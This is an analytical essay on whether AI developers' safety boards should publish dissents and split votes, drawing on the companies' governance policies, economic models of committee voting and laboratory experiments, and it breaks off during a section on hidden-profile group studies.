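# Should safety boards at AI developers publish dissents and split votes?

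## What AI safety boards decide and what could be published

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly judge for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. They test it for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and then a few people decide what the results mean. These people are employees, company directors and, at Anthropic, outside trustees. A *safety board* is any group at an AI developer that advises on, makes or oversees decisions about severe risk, whether its members are employees, directors or trustees.

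Outsiders usually see the board's conclusion and part of the evidence, but they seldom learn how divided the members were. A seven-member board can issue the same announcement whether it approves a model unanimously or by 4 to 3, though a reader who knew the vote was split would have more reason to worry about the model. The case for publishing disagreements depends on whether doing so would improve the board's decisions and whether it would give the public better grounds for trusting them.

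Publication could make decisions better or worse. Members who know that others will judge them may prepare better, which is the *discipline effect*. They may also keep their doubts to themselves, which is the *conformity effect*. Both effects come from *career concerns*, members' wish to look able or loyal to the people who control their future jobs and standing.

A ruling from November 2026 shows how little information outsiders may have. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, wrote in an amended prospectus that it had "made a determination" that it had met a safety policy threshold concerning AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement of the ruling on the company's news or policy pages. The ruling was based on what Anthropic expected from future models, and the company's assessment of its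 newest released model, dated a day earlier, put that model below the threshold.

The decision had been close for months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, the company's published assessment of the severe risks of its models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the policy's threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the private figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against the policy's factor of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations, though apparently not all, leaned towards "not crossed". The prospectus uses "we", which doesn't show whether the people who made the November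 ruling agreed with one another.

### Who decides

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of company leaders, makes the first judgment. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the SAG reviews the test results, judges how capable the model is and whether the planned safeguards suffice, and sends a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates). Leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation and makes the final decision on release. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

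The SAG has limited independence from the leadership it advises. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, which it can renew, and picks its chair. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster", in OpenAI's word. The framework has no voting rule for the SAG. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the framework as written would allow a chair to send leadership a recommendation that most members opposed.

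These rules come from version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to revise the document before any of its models reached "Critical", the highest capability level, so a later version may differ. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for Californian and European law, refers to the same appendix for details of who approves a deployment. It adds the board of the company's Irish subsidiary as another overseer for European purposes, but it has no voting rule either.

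Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, company experts draft each risk report and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, then review the report and the criticism, judge whether the assessment is adequate, and decide on any development or release that depends on it. Afterwards they share the decision, the report and the internal criticism with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of outside trustees.

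An exception applies when Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose high risk across the industry, but wants to go ahead partly because its own models add relatively little to the risk other developers' models already pose. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the report. No other step in the procedure gives people outside management a veto, and this one covers what is probably the most contestable argument a developer can make.

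Anthropic designed the LTBT as an independent body of five trustees that selects members of the company's board. The trustees hold no equity in the company. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined them in July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Since a policy revision in April, trustees can request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewers, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). How much power the trust has is debatable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's prospectus as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust.

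The scaling policy has no voting rule for the board or the LTBT, and no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the RSO. It does not explicitly require both of them to approve a release, though presumably both must.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, since revised, named three councils that might review the company's response when a model nears a dangerous capability level: its own AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A model that had reached such a level could become generally available only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" had found its safety case, the written argument that the model is safe enough, to be adequate. On paper, that is close to a power to halt a release, but the framework did not specify which council would decide in a given case, who sat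 on it, whether its members voted, or whether Google's executives could overrule them.

No developer commits its safety board to a vote in these policies. Company directors ordinarily act by voting, so the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic presumably vote on safety matters too, but the advisers and executives who make the first and most technical judgments may simply talk until someone sums up. A developer that wanted to publish split votes from the SAG would first have to hold votes there.

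A count would also leave out disagreement between bodies. If the SAG unanimously advised against a release and the chief executive went ahead, the count would show no dissent within the group, despite a very serious disagreement. OpenAI promises in its framework to publish its reasoning for major deployments and any other decisive context, but it does not explicitly promise to publish the SAG's recommendation or to disclose that leadership rejected it.

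### Three different decisions

Approving a model involves at least three judgments, and a board member can agree with one and object to another.

The first is the *threshold determination*, a formal ruling on whether a model has reached a capability level named in the developer's policy. At OpenAI, staff run automated tests with score levels fixed in advance and compile the results in a report. The SAG can then rule that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as trials by human experts. The scores alone do not settle the ruling. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology if it gives novices "meaningful" help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what they could have done with the tools of 2021. Two competent biologists could disagree about whether the same results show "meaningful" help.

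Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research leaves even more to judgment. One way to meet it is to satisfy three conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect as much progress in one year as it would otherwise see in two. Automation, as opposed to more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial share of the doubling. And the trend, if it continues, must seem likely to lead to still faster acceleration. A board member could accept the doubling but doubt that automation accounts for a substantial share of it.

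Members may also differ over the burden of proof. OpenAI reports in the Frontier Governance Framework that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that the model had crossed it. Two members who agree on every fact can vote differently if one requires proof that the model is dangerous and the other requires proof that it is not. Readers could not learn this from a vote count alone, such as 5 to 2.

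The next decision is the *recommendation on safeguards*. OpenAI's staff list the ways a model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the risk that remains. The SAG may say it is confident in the safeguards and recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. Disagreement is partly about engineering, such as whether a filter will stop a determined attacker, and partly about how much remaining risk counts as "sufficiently minimized".

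*Release* is a different kind of decision because developers openly consider benefits as well as risks. OpenAI's leadership makes the go or no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. Anthropic commits to explaining in its risk reports whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and why. A board member who agrees with colleagues about the model's abilities and safeguards can still think releasing it is a mistake.

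Dissenters on a safety board may want either more or less caution than the majority. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A colleague who dissented from that decision would presumably have wanted to release sooner. If a board published only its vote count, readers who assume that dissenters are always the more cautious members would sometimes be wrong.

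Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months rather than with each new model, and each report covers many models. A dissent from a report might therefore have little to do with a model launched the same week. To be useful, a disclosure would have to specify which decision it concerns.

### The choices in a disclosure rule

A *dissent* is a member's recorded disagreement with the board's decision or recommendation. A *split vote* is a non-unanimous decision reported as a count, such as 5 to 2. The board publishes each member's name and vote in an *attributed vote*, and only the count in an *unattributed vote*. A *separate opinion* is a member's written reasons for disagreeing with the result or only with the majority's reasoning. *Hidden dissent* is a member's disagreement that does not appear in the recorded vote, even if the member voiced it in the meeting.

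From these a developer can build rules of very different strength. The table takes a board of seven.

| What the board publishes | What a reader learns | When, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone disagreed | The decision was not unanimous. One doubter and three look alike. | The board could tell the public on the day of the decision and give little else away. |
| The count | The vote was 5 to 2, but not who the two were, what they wanted or why. | Prompt publication lets colleagues and reporters guess at names. Delay makes guessing less rewarding. |
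| The names | Which members dissented, and over time how each tends to vote. | Management probably knows already. Publication adds future employers, investors and the press. |
| The reasons | Whether the dispute was about facts, safeguards or acceptable risk. | Directors, trustees or a regulator could read the full text, and the public an edited one. |
| The full transcript | Doubts that members raised and then dropped, including some hidden dissent. | Immediate release may change what members are willing to say. Late release cannot inform a decision about a model already in use. |

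The steps do not have to come in this order. A board could publish reasons without names, which would let outsiders test the argument while sparing its author some of the pressure. Anonymity is hard to preserve on a small body, though. If the chief executive and the RSO are the only two deciders, any published count would expose both of them, and in a group of seven specialists, the one objection about virology may identify its author. Directors also worry that a record could expose them to legal liability.

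Reasons are the most informative item to publish and the hardest to publish safely. A good dissent on safeguards might explain how an attacker could get past them. Anthropic's policy already allows redactions for legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy, and commits the company to disclosing that each redaction exists. The same rules could cover separate opinions, but management could also use them to weaken an opinion unless someone outside management had a say in what was redacted.

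These companies already disclose some information to limited audiences. OpenAI has committed to documenting the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and its employees can ask for a summary of the recommendations. Anthropic shares the unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees. When it commissions a full external review, it asks the reviewer to state publicly any disagreement with the report's key claims and the reasons for it. It has made no similar commitment to publish the internal criticism that reaches the chief executive, the board and the trustees. In practice, developers' disclosures about internal disagreement have been patchy.

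### Dissent is not whistleblowing

AI developers have mainly built channels for whistleblowers, who allege that someone has broken a rule or hidden a danger. Dissenters need a different channel because they think their colleagues followed the procedure but reached the wrong answer. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its scaling policy anonymously or by name, offers more than one recipient, promises protection from retaliation, and sends complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct to at least one board member. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of its framework or about how the company is carrying it out. Neither process requires the company to tell the public when members of a safety board thought a lawful, properly documented release was unwise.

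A leak differs from both because someone discloses without authority and chooses what to release and when. Readers get one side of the argument, and colleagues learn to be careful about what they write down. Under a disclosure rule, members know before they speak what the board will publish, when, and under whose name. Any discipline or conformity effect would depend on that knowledge, since members can adjust their behaviour only to publicity they expect.

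## How publicity changes votes in formal models of committees

Outsiders can learn something from a vote count only if the votes reflect what the members privately think. The Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785, describes the ideal case. A group votes on a question with one right answer. All members are equally accurate, each is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent. Under those conditions, a majority vote is more reliable than a single member's vote, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows.

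Suppose five reviewers independently judge whether an AI model is safe, and each is right 70% of the time. There are ten ways to choose which three of the five are right, so the chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 30.9%. The chance that exactly four are right is 36.0%, and the chance that all five are right is 16.8%. The majority is therefore right 83.7% of the time. If the other four copy the first reviewer to speak, the group is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

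### What a reader can infer from the count

A reader who trusts the votes can work backwards from them. If each reviewer is right with probability p, whether or not the model is safe, then

odds of safety after the vote = odds before the vote × (p / (1 − p))^d

where d is the number of "safe" votes minus the number of "unsafe" votes. The term p / (1 − p) is a likelihood ratio: a "safe" vote is that many times more likely when the model is safe than when it is not. For a 70% reviewer it is 7/3. The table starts from even odds.

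| Vote for "safe" | Odds multiply by | Chance the model is safe | Share of "safe" majorities with this count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 2.3 | 70% | 44% |
| 4 to 1 | 12.7 | 92.7% | 39% |
| 5 to 0 | 69.2 | 98.6% | 17% |

A reader who knows only that the majority voted "safe" should put the chance that the majority is right at 83.7%. If the reader also knew the vote count, they could tell a 70% case from a 98.6% case, a large difference when the decision is about a catastrophe.

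Only the margin matters in this formula, so a 5 to 2 vote on a board of seven and a 4 to 1 vote on a board of five are equally strong evidence. The margin is not enough if reviewers differ in skill. The vote of a reviewer who is right 90% of the time changes the odds by a factor of 9, more than the votes of two 70% reviewers combined (about 5.4). A reader who knew the members' track records could therefore learn more from votes published with names than from the count alone.

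Unanimity should also be fairly rare. If these five reviewers voted independently, only about one "safe" majority in six would be 5 to 0. Even at 90% accuracy, about four majorities in ten would include a dissent. If a board approves every model unanimously, its members are probably not voting independently, unless they are much better reviewers or their cases are much easier.

The formula works only if votes are independent and sincere. If everyone copies the first speaker, a 5 to 0 vote implies a 70% chance of safety, but a reader using the formula would calculate 98.6%. Copying is a familiar risk when people vote aloud in turn. Boyer-Kassem and Imbert (2024), in *Group-Decision Making With Balanced Procedures*, propose an oral voting procedure meant to remove nearly all of this conformity. Reviewers can also make the same mistake without copying anyone, for instance if they all rely on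 one flawed staff report.

Honest discussion also makes votes less independent, because members share what they know. Suppose three reviewers start out thinking "safe" and two "unsafe", and they share all their information. If they want the same thing, they should all reach the same conclusion and vote 5 to 0, even though the evidence still supports only a 70% chance of safety. The published count would be more informative if the board recorded members' views before the discussion as well as after it.

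### Publishing the vote or the outcome

None of this involves career concerns. Economists had reason to expect career concerns to make openness attractive, because an employer who sees more of what an employee does can usually reward good work more accurately. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, showed that this reasoning can fail when the employee is an expert who wants to look able. Prat finds that it helps for the employer to see the consequence of the expert's action, but that seeing the action itself can do harm.

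Prat's abstract worked example translates easily to a lone safety reviewer. In this version, half of all reviewers are skilled, but nobody knows which, including the reviewers. Half of all AI models are dangerous. A skilled reviewer always recognises a dangerous model but can only guess when the model is safe. An unskilled reviewer guesses every time. The reviewer cares only about the employer's opinion of their skill.

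In the first case, the employer learns only whether the reviewer's call was right. If the reviewer reports honestly, the call is right 5/8 of the time. A correct call raises the employer's estimate that the reviewer is skilled from 50% to 60%, and a mistake lowers it to 40%. The best way to look skilled is to be right, so the reviewer reports honestly.

If the employer also sees the call and expects honest reports, a correct call of "dangerous" raises its estimate that the reviewer is skilled to 67%, because skilled reviewers are better at spotting danger. A false alarm or a correct "safe" leaves the estimate at 50%. A wrong "safe" drops it to zero, because a skilled reviewer never misses a dangerous model. Calling "dangerous" is never worse for the reviewer's reputation and sometimes better, so even a reviewer who privately thinks the model is safe will call it dangerous. The call is then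 right only half the time, and the employer learns nothing about who is skilled.

In this case conformity produces false alarms. Members vote the way the audience expects an able person to vote. If the audience admired reviewers who cleared models quickly, the same pressure would suppress warnings.

Prat also shows that publication does harm only if one answer is much better evidence of skill than the other. If skilled reviewers in the example could also recognise a safe model at least 75% of the time, they would still report honestly in public, and the employer would learn more about their ability.

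The expert must also expect outsiders to learn if the decision was wrong. "Conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure," Prat writes, and the more likely outsiders are to see the consequence, the more safely an employer can reveal the action. Prat concludes that decisions should stay private until people can see how they turned out. This is hard for AI safety boards to apply, because nobody finds out whether a model the board blocked would have caused a disaster, and if a released model had a 2% chance of causing one, a year without a disaster is very weak evidence that the board was right.

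### Secret ballots and the voting rule

Prat's model has a single expert, while *Decision making in committees* (Levy 2007) considers several careerists who vote together. If the votes are secret, outsiders judge each member by the group's decision, and how much they can infer from it depends on the voting rule. For example, if a panel of three must be unanimous to approve a reform, outsiders know after an approval that all three voted yes, but after a refusal they know only that at least one voted no.

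Levy finds that when votes are secret, committee members vote more often for the outcome the voting rule favors. If a reform needs a supermajority, for example, they vote against it more often, which makes it even less likely to pass than the rule alone would. When outsiders can see individual votes, this effect disappears and the committee becomes more likely to accept reforms.

For a safety board, the effect of publishing votes would depend on which decision needs the supermajority. If a release needed five votes out of seven, Levy's result suggests that the board would be more cautious with secret ballots than with published votes. If blocking a release needed five votes instead, members would presumably be slower to object under secret ballots, so publication would help the objectors.

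In Levy's model, a secret procedure may lead to better decisions than an open one, given the right voting rule. Gersbach and Hahn point out in *Should the individual voting records of central bankers be published?* (2008) that Levy's three experts each know about a different matter, and that the model does not include reappointment. The model fits a board of a virologist, a security engineer and a lawyer better than it fits five people judging the same test results.

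An advisory group such as OpenAI's SAG has no binding voting rule, but the person it advises may effectively set one. *Voting to Persuade* (Wong, Yang and Zhao, 2022) models a decision-maker who sees every adviser's vote before deciding whether to abandon the status quo. The more attached the decision-maker is to the status quo, the more advisers must agree before he or she will abandon it. A chief executive set on releasing a model might disregard a 4 to 3 vote against release and yield only to a near-unanimous one.

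### Why committees present a united front

In *On Committees of Experts*, Visser and Swank (2005) model a committee whose members all judge the same question, which is whether to go ahead with a project that at first sight looks not worth doing. Competent members can tell whether the project is good and incompetent ones guess, but members do not know which kind they are. They care about both the project and looking competent, and outsiders never find out whether the project was good.

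Competent members see the truth and therefore agree with each other, so a disagreement proves that at least one member is incompetent. Suppose that half of all experts are competent and the committee has two members. Outsiders who knew that the two had agreed would raise their estimate of the chance that each is competent from 50% to 60%. If they knew of a disagreement, they would lower it to 33% for both members, including the one who won the argument, because they cannot tell which one was wrong. Both members would therefore rather say in public that they had agreed all along.

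Outsiders expect this and ignore what members say about the meeting, but they can still learn from the decision itself. In the two-member case, the project deserves approval only if both members privately favour it, so approval suggests that they agreed, while rejection may mean that they disagreed. If half of all experts are competent, approval leaves each member's reputation at 60% and rejection leaves it at about 45%. When even the member who cares less about reputation values that gap more than the loss they expect from the project, the members will sometimes approve a project on mixed evidence.

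This should worry anyone who thinks a dangerous model should need near-unanimous approval. The stricter the standard, the more a release looks like proof that the experts agreed, and the more it tempts a board that wants to look competent. If release is expected and a halt would be a surprise, the board is tempted to halt instead. Neither temptation arises when a simple majority of favourable views is the right standard. On a five-member committee, approvals then rest on three, four or five favourable views and rejections on two, one or none, so members agree equally often behind both decisions and neither decision makes the board look more competent.

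Members who care most about their reputation also have the most reason to mislead their colleagues before the vote. Visser and Swank give the example of a committee deciding whether to approve a project, in which two members care little about reputation and three care a great deal. Under a unanimity rule, the first two effectively decide, but the other three exaggerate the project's merits, so nobody can use what they say. Under a majority rule, those three share their information honestly with one another, and the first two slant theirs. The decision then draws on three honest views instead of two, but the people making it have a stronger urge to approve.

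The united front depends heavily on the assumption that competent people agree. They may often disagree on a question such as what counts as "meaningful" help to a novice. An audience that understood this would think less badly of a split board, and a separate opinion explaining the dispute might help the audience understand. Visser and Swank also accept that some members want to be seen to dissent, either to show independence or because they represent a group that expects it. This might be truer of an outside trustee than of an employee.

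A developer could not stop board members from presenting a united front simply by publishing more of the meeting. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, predict that members who must publish verbatim transcripts will settle matters privately beforehand. Even when meetings are secret, members have an audience in their colleagues, who hear the whole discussion. Swank and Visser (2018), in *Committees As Active Audiences*, distinguish a member's reputation with colleagues from their reputation with the public.

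### When votes affect who keeps the job

Gersbach and Hahn model how publicity affects both a committee's decisions and its membership. Half of the candidates for a central bank's council are able, meaning they identify the right interest rate with a probability p above one half. The rest can only guess. All candidates know which kind they are and want reappointment above all. Members may vote at once or wait to see how others vote. The government later learns which rate was right and decides whom to reappoint.

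If votes are secret, the government can only keep or dismiss the whole council, so weaker members want the council to be right, and they wait and follow the able ones. If votes are public, waiting would reveal that a member is weak. Weak members therefore vote at once, as if they knew the answer, and have a 50% chance of being right and keeping their jobs. Their guesses reduce the able members' influence on the decision.

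Publication has a benefit later on, because the government can replace the individuals who were wrong. With five members, and able ones right 80% of the time, Gersbach and Hahn's formulas give these chances of a correct decision:

| | Secret votes | Published votes |
|---|---|---|
| First term | 84.0% | 76.5% |
| Second term | 84.6% | 86.0% |

The later gain is small because half of the weak members guess right and stay, some able members are unlucky and are replaced, and half of the replacements are weak too. Gersbach and Hahn computed the results for many combinations of council size and ability. The early loss was larger than the later gain in every case, but they had no general proof.

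They propose removing the prize of reappointment by having members serve a single, possibly very long, term. Weak members would then have no reason to pretend. The SAG's renewable one-year terms are close to the opposite. The harm in this model also comes from the appointer seeing the votes. If leadership already knows who said what in the SAG, its members face that pressure whether or not the vote count is published.

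Gersbach and Hahn expect publication to produce more split votes, because less able members stop following the more able ones. Visser and Swank's reasoning suggests fewer, because members hide their disagreements. The predictions differ because Gersbach and Hahn assume that outsiders learn the right answer before reappointment, so a member can gain by being right when the others are wrong. In Visser and Swank's model, outsiders never learn the answer and have to treat agreement as the sign of competence. AI safety boards seem closer to Visser and Swank's model on most release decisions. They may be closer to Gersbach and Hahn's on some threshold determinations, where later testing can show whether an AI model had an ability. Economists have tested such predictions in the laboratory and on central bank records.

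### Models that favour openness

The case for secrecy weakens when members have to work for their information. In Gersbach and Hahn's 2008 model, able members have good judgment without working for it. In their later paper, *Information acquisition and transparency in committees* (2012), members can improve their judgment through effort. Publication then makes members work harder, which makes correct decisions more likely and leaves the people they serve better off from the start. This discipline effect could be substantial on a board whose members must read hundreds of pages of test results.

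Publishing votes can also help when members want different things. In *Voting transparency and conflicting interests in central bank councils* (2001), Gersbach and Hahn modelled central bankers who differ in their aims instead of their ability, and found that members gain nothing by misrepresenting their preferences. Public votes can therefore help the appointer recognise members who share the public's aims. On a safety board, the relevant difference might be how much risk a member would accept for a commercial gain.

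That argument depends on the appointer wanting what the public wants. In *Voting Transparency in a Monetary Union* (2013), Gersbach and Hahn found that publishing votes lowers overall welfare when national politicians appoint the members of a shared central bank, because it gives members a reason to please their own governments. In a column on the European Central Bank, *Should the ECB publish its minutes?* (2013), they opposed publishing votes by name but supported summary minutes without names, which would let the public follow the argument without showing each government how its appointee voted.

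Sibert (2003), in *Monetary policy committees*, favours publishing individual votes. In Sibert's model, policymakers want a reputation for being tough on inflation. A central bank can be tempted to let prices rise faster than people expect, and a member who resists now will be more credible later. Sibert finds that keeping individual votes secret increases the temptation to inflate and lowers expected welfare. The result depends on members wanting a reputation for something the public needs them to do. Publishing safety board members' votes would encourage them to resist commercial pressure if they wanted to be known for resisting it, but not if they wanted to be known as reliable colleagues.

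The audience can also be a faction. In Stasavage's 2007 model of private and public deliberation, as Gersbach and Hahn summarise it, openness may polarise opinion when decision-makers are under pressure from outside interests. A member with a constituency to satisfy has a reason to use a public statement to prove loyalty instead of sharing inconvenient information. On a safety board, one member might write for campaigners who want a pause and another for investors who want a launch, and neither would concede a colleague's good point.

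In the model of Name-Correa and Yildirim (2019), committee members fear blame from interested observers for an unpopular vote. Members dislike this pressure, but a moderate amount can improve the group's decision. The model favors public voting when the fear is small and secret voting when it is large. Public voting is especially useful when the members or the voting rule are already strongly biased against the alternative being voted on. A board whose members hold equity in the company might have such a bias against delaying a profitable release.

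### Conditions that favour publication or secrecy

Whether publication helps a safety board depends first on the board's members. If they are poorly prepared, or too willing to accept risk for profit, outside scrutiny gives them a reason to change. If they are already diligent and share the public's aims, publication mainly gives them a reason to vote for whatever looks good.

The effect of publication also depends on who would learn something new from it. An employee whose manager was in the meeting has already taken the career risk of speaking up, so publication would mainly add public blame and perhaps some credit from people outside the company. The balance could be quite different for an outside trustee whom management cannot dismiss and who may be the only board member with that background.

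Delaying publication helps when the truth will come out later. If further testing could confirm or refute a threshold determination within a year, the board could reasonably publish each member's vote after that year, because members would then expect readers to judge them on accuracy. If nobody will ever know who was right, delay spares members some immediate pressure but doesn't give them this incentive to be accurate. In those cases, an unattributed count is safer. It preserves the margin, which is all a reader needs for the jury formula if members are about equally accurate, and it doesn't identify the dissenters if the board is large enough. Limiting members to a single term would reduce the pressure further, whichever form the board published.

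## Laboratory experiments on open voting and dissent

Economists have trouble testing these models on real committees because outsiders cannot see how able or how biased each member is. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides who is well informed and who has a reason to vote the wrong way, and can then change what the audience sees. Two experiments vary what the audience sees of members' votes. Others test whether disagreement helps a group find the right answer. This second kind cannot show whether publishing dissent helps, because a group could benefit from disagreement that it never publishes.

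### Showing votes to an observer

In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes (2018) tested three levels of openness on 132 students in Zurich. In each of 20 rounds, two students voted and a third, the observer, judged them. A coin toss picked a blue jar or a red one, and the voters had to work out which. Each voter had a one in four chance of being well informed, which meant receiving a ball of the jar's colour. Otherwise, the voter drew a ball from the jar, where only 11 of the 20 balls matched its colour. The voters first sent each other a message naming a colour, then chatted for 90 seconds and voted. Red won only if both voted for it.

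Voters' pay depended only on how likely the observer thought they were to be well informed, so they earned nothing for a correct decision. The observer earned more for judging this accurately. A voter whom the observer rated 60% likely to be well informed got 120 points, worth 18 Swiss francs if the round was one of the four that counted for pay. Students earned about 57 francs for two hours.

Observers always learned the jar's colour and the pair's decision. In some sessions they learned nothing else, in some they also saw each student's vote, and in the rest they read the messages and chat as well. A 2016 draft of the paper gives these error rates:

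| What the observer saw | Wrong when the jar was blue | Wrong when the jar was red | Wrong overall | Model's prediction overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The decision only | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% | 25.3% |
| The decision and each vote | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% | 25.3% |
| The decision, votes and discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% | 33.8% |

Openness changed the kind of mistakes the pairs made more than the number. The overall gap of about six points between the top and bottom rows could be due to chance, since the standard errors are 3.1 and 3.5 points. The gaps for each colour are much harder to explain by chance.

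Suppose red means releasing a model and blue means holding it back. Showing the votes would then cut the share of dangerous models the pair released from 28% to 16%, but raise the share of safe models it held back from 26% to 46%. A public that fears a catastrophe far more than a delay would accept that trade. But if release were the default and a halt needed both votes, the same behaviour would lead to the release of a larger share of dangerous models.

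The pairs struggled to choose red because poorly informed students were reluctant to change their minds in front of the observer. In some rounds, the jar was red, one student knew it, and the other had drawn a blue ball. When observers saw only the decision, the poorly informed student always deferred, so these pairs never made a mistake. When observers could follow everything, deferring revealed that the student was poorly informed, and 45% of these pairs wrongly chose blue. Of the students who told their partner in the open chat that they were well informed, 51% were lying.

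The middle row is the most relevant to a safety board because it corresponds to publishing each member's vote while keeping the discussion private. Error rates there were close to those under full openness, although in theory publishing votes should have done no harm, since members could still speak freely before voting. Publishing votes damaged the private discussion. About 19% of the well-informed students lied to their partner about the colour, and another 5% sent no colour. Their rating depended only on their own vote, so misleading a partner could not lower it and may have made them stand out.

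In other respects the students were more honest than the model predicted. It implied that under full openness no poorly informed student would vote against their own first message, but 31% did. Observers who saw only the decision also overestimated the average voter's chance of being well informed, putting it at 42% when the true figure was 25%. Both tendencies probably weakened the effect of openness.

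### Votes when members have a stake

Fehrler and Hughes's students had no reason to prefer either colour. In *Public Versus Secret Voting in Committees*, Mattozzi and Nakaguma (2023) added such a reason. Their comparison also differed slightly, because they use "secret voting" to mean unattributed voting.

According to a 2022 version of the paper, 216 students in Bologna played 30 paid rounds in groups of three, choosing blue or yellow by majority. In each round, a student had an even chance of learning the right colour for certain or learning nothing. Students could abstain. Everyone in the group earned 10 points if the group chose correctly. Each student also had a personal colour, picked at random, and earned a bonus if the group chose it, worth 1 point in some sessions and 14 in others.

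Mattozzi and Nakaguma gave participants a fixed reward for voting correctly, 1 point to represent unattributed votes and 9 points to represent attributed ones. They used this reward in place of human observers, whom earlier experimenters had found to be erratic judges. They therefore assumed that a public vote rewards members for being right, and tested what follows from that. If a board's real audience rewarded loyalty instead, the results would not apply.

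| Bonus for the personal colour | Correct decisions, unattributed votes | Correct decisions, attributed votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| 14 points | 66.5% | 77.8% |

When the bonus was large, attribution helped. Among students who knew the right colour but would earn the bonus for the wrong one, 79% voted correctly when votes were attributed, compared with 41% when they were not. This is a kind of discipline effect, but on honesty rather than preparation.

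With the small bonus, attribution made little difference over the whole session, but in the last five rounds it lowered the share of correct decisions from 89% to 77%. The group did best when students who knew nothing abstained and left the choice to those who knew. Half of the students who knew nothing abstained under unattributed voting, but only 22% did under attributed voting, where the chance of 9 points made guessing worthwhile. A security engineer on a safety board who cannot judge a virology result may also be tempted to guess, since a published abstention can look like incompetence.

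The model predicted the direction of these effects better than their size. It implied that with the large bonus and unattributed votes, no student would vote for the right colour against their own interest, yet 41% did. In an earlier run with 144 other students, when a correct vote earned nothing under secrecy, 22% did. That reward differed by one point, or one euro cent, between the two runs, which also differed in other ways. The earlier run also showed the main findings on abstention and honest voting.

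Mattozzi and Nakaguma conclude that votes should be public where members have strong private or ideological interests, and secret on committees of technical experts whose biases are small. An AI safety board can fit both descriptions, because its members judge technical evidence and some may own shares that would gain value from a launch.

### Hidden profiles

These voting tasks are simple enough for one well-informed member to know the answer. On a safety board, each member is more likely to know only part of it. Psychologists study this situation with a task called a *hidden profile*, in which the facts all members share point to the wrong choice and the facts each member holds alone point to the right one.

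For example, three reviewers must choose between two safeguards, a filter and a monitoring system. All three know the filter's two merits and the monitoring system's single flaw. Each also knows only one of the filter's three flaws and one of the monitoring system's three merits, and no two reviewers know the same ones.

| Safeguard | What each reviewer sees | What the three know together |
|---|---|---|
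| Filter | 2 merits, 1 flaw | 2 merits, 3 flaws |
| Monitor | 1 merit, 1 flaw | 3 merits, 1 flaw |

Each reviewer arrives preferring the filter. If they vote immediately, they choose it 3 to 0, even though it is the worse option, and an outsider who treated the votes as independent judgments would take the count as strong evidence that they chose well. The reviewers can discover the mistake only by discussing facts that only one of them knows.

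Groups are bad at pooling information that their members hold separately. In a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, 83% of groups found the best option when every member had all the facts, compared with 18% when the facts were scattered among members. Several later studies replicated the finding. Members tend to discuss what everyone already knows and to bring up facts that support the view they arrived with.

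In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested whether disagreement helps groups make better decisions. Groups of three students chose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and the others each had four good and six bad. Each student received a sheet listing only six of the ten points for each candidate, selected so that the best candidate looked worse than the rest. Students studied their sheets, privately wrote down a preference, and then had to reach a unanimous decision without the sheets. Each student received 9 euros, and members of successful groups entered a draw for music vouchers.

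| Situation before the discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| All three had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

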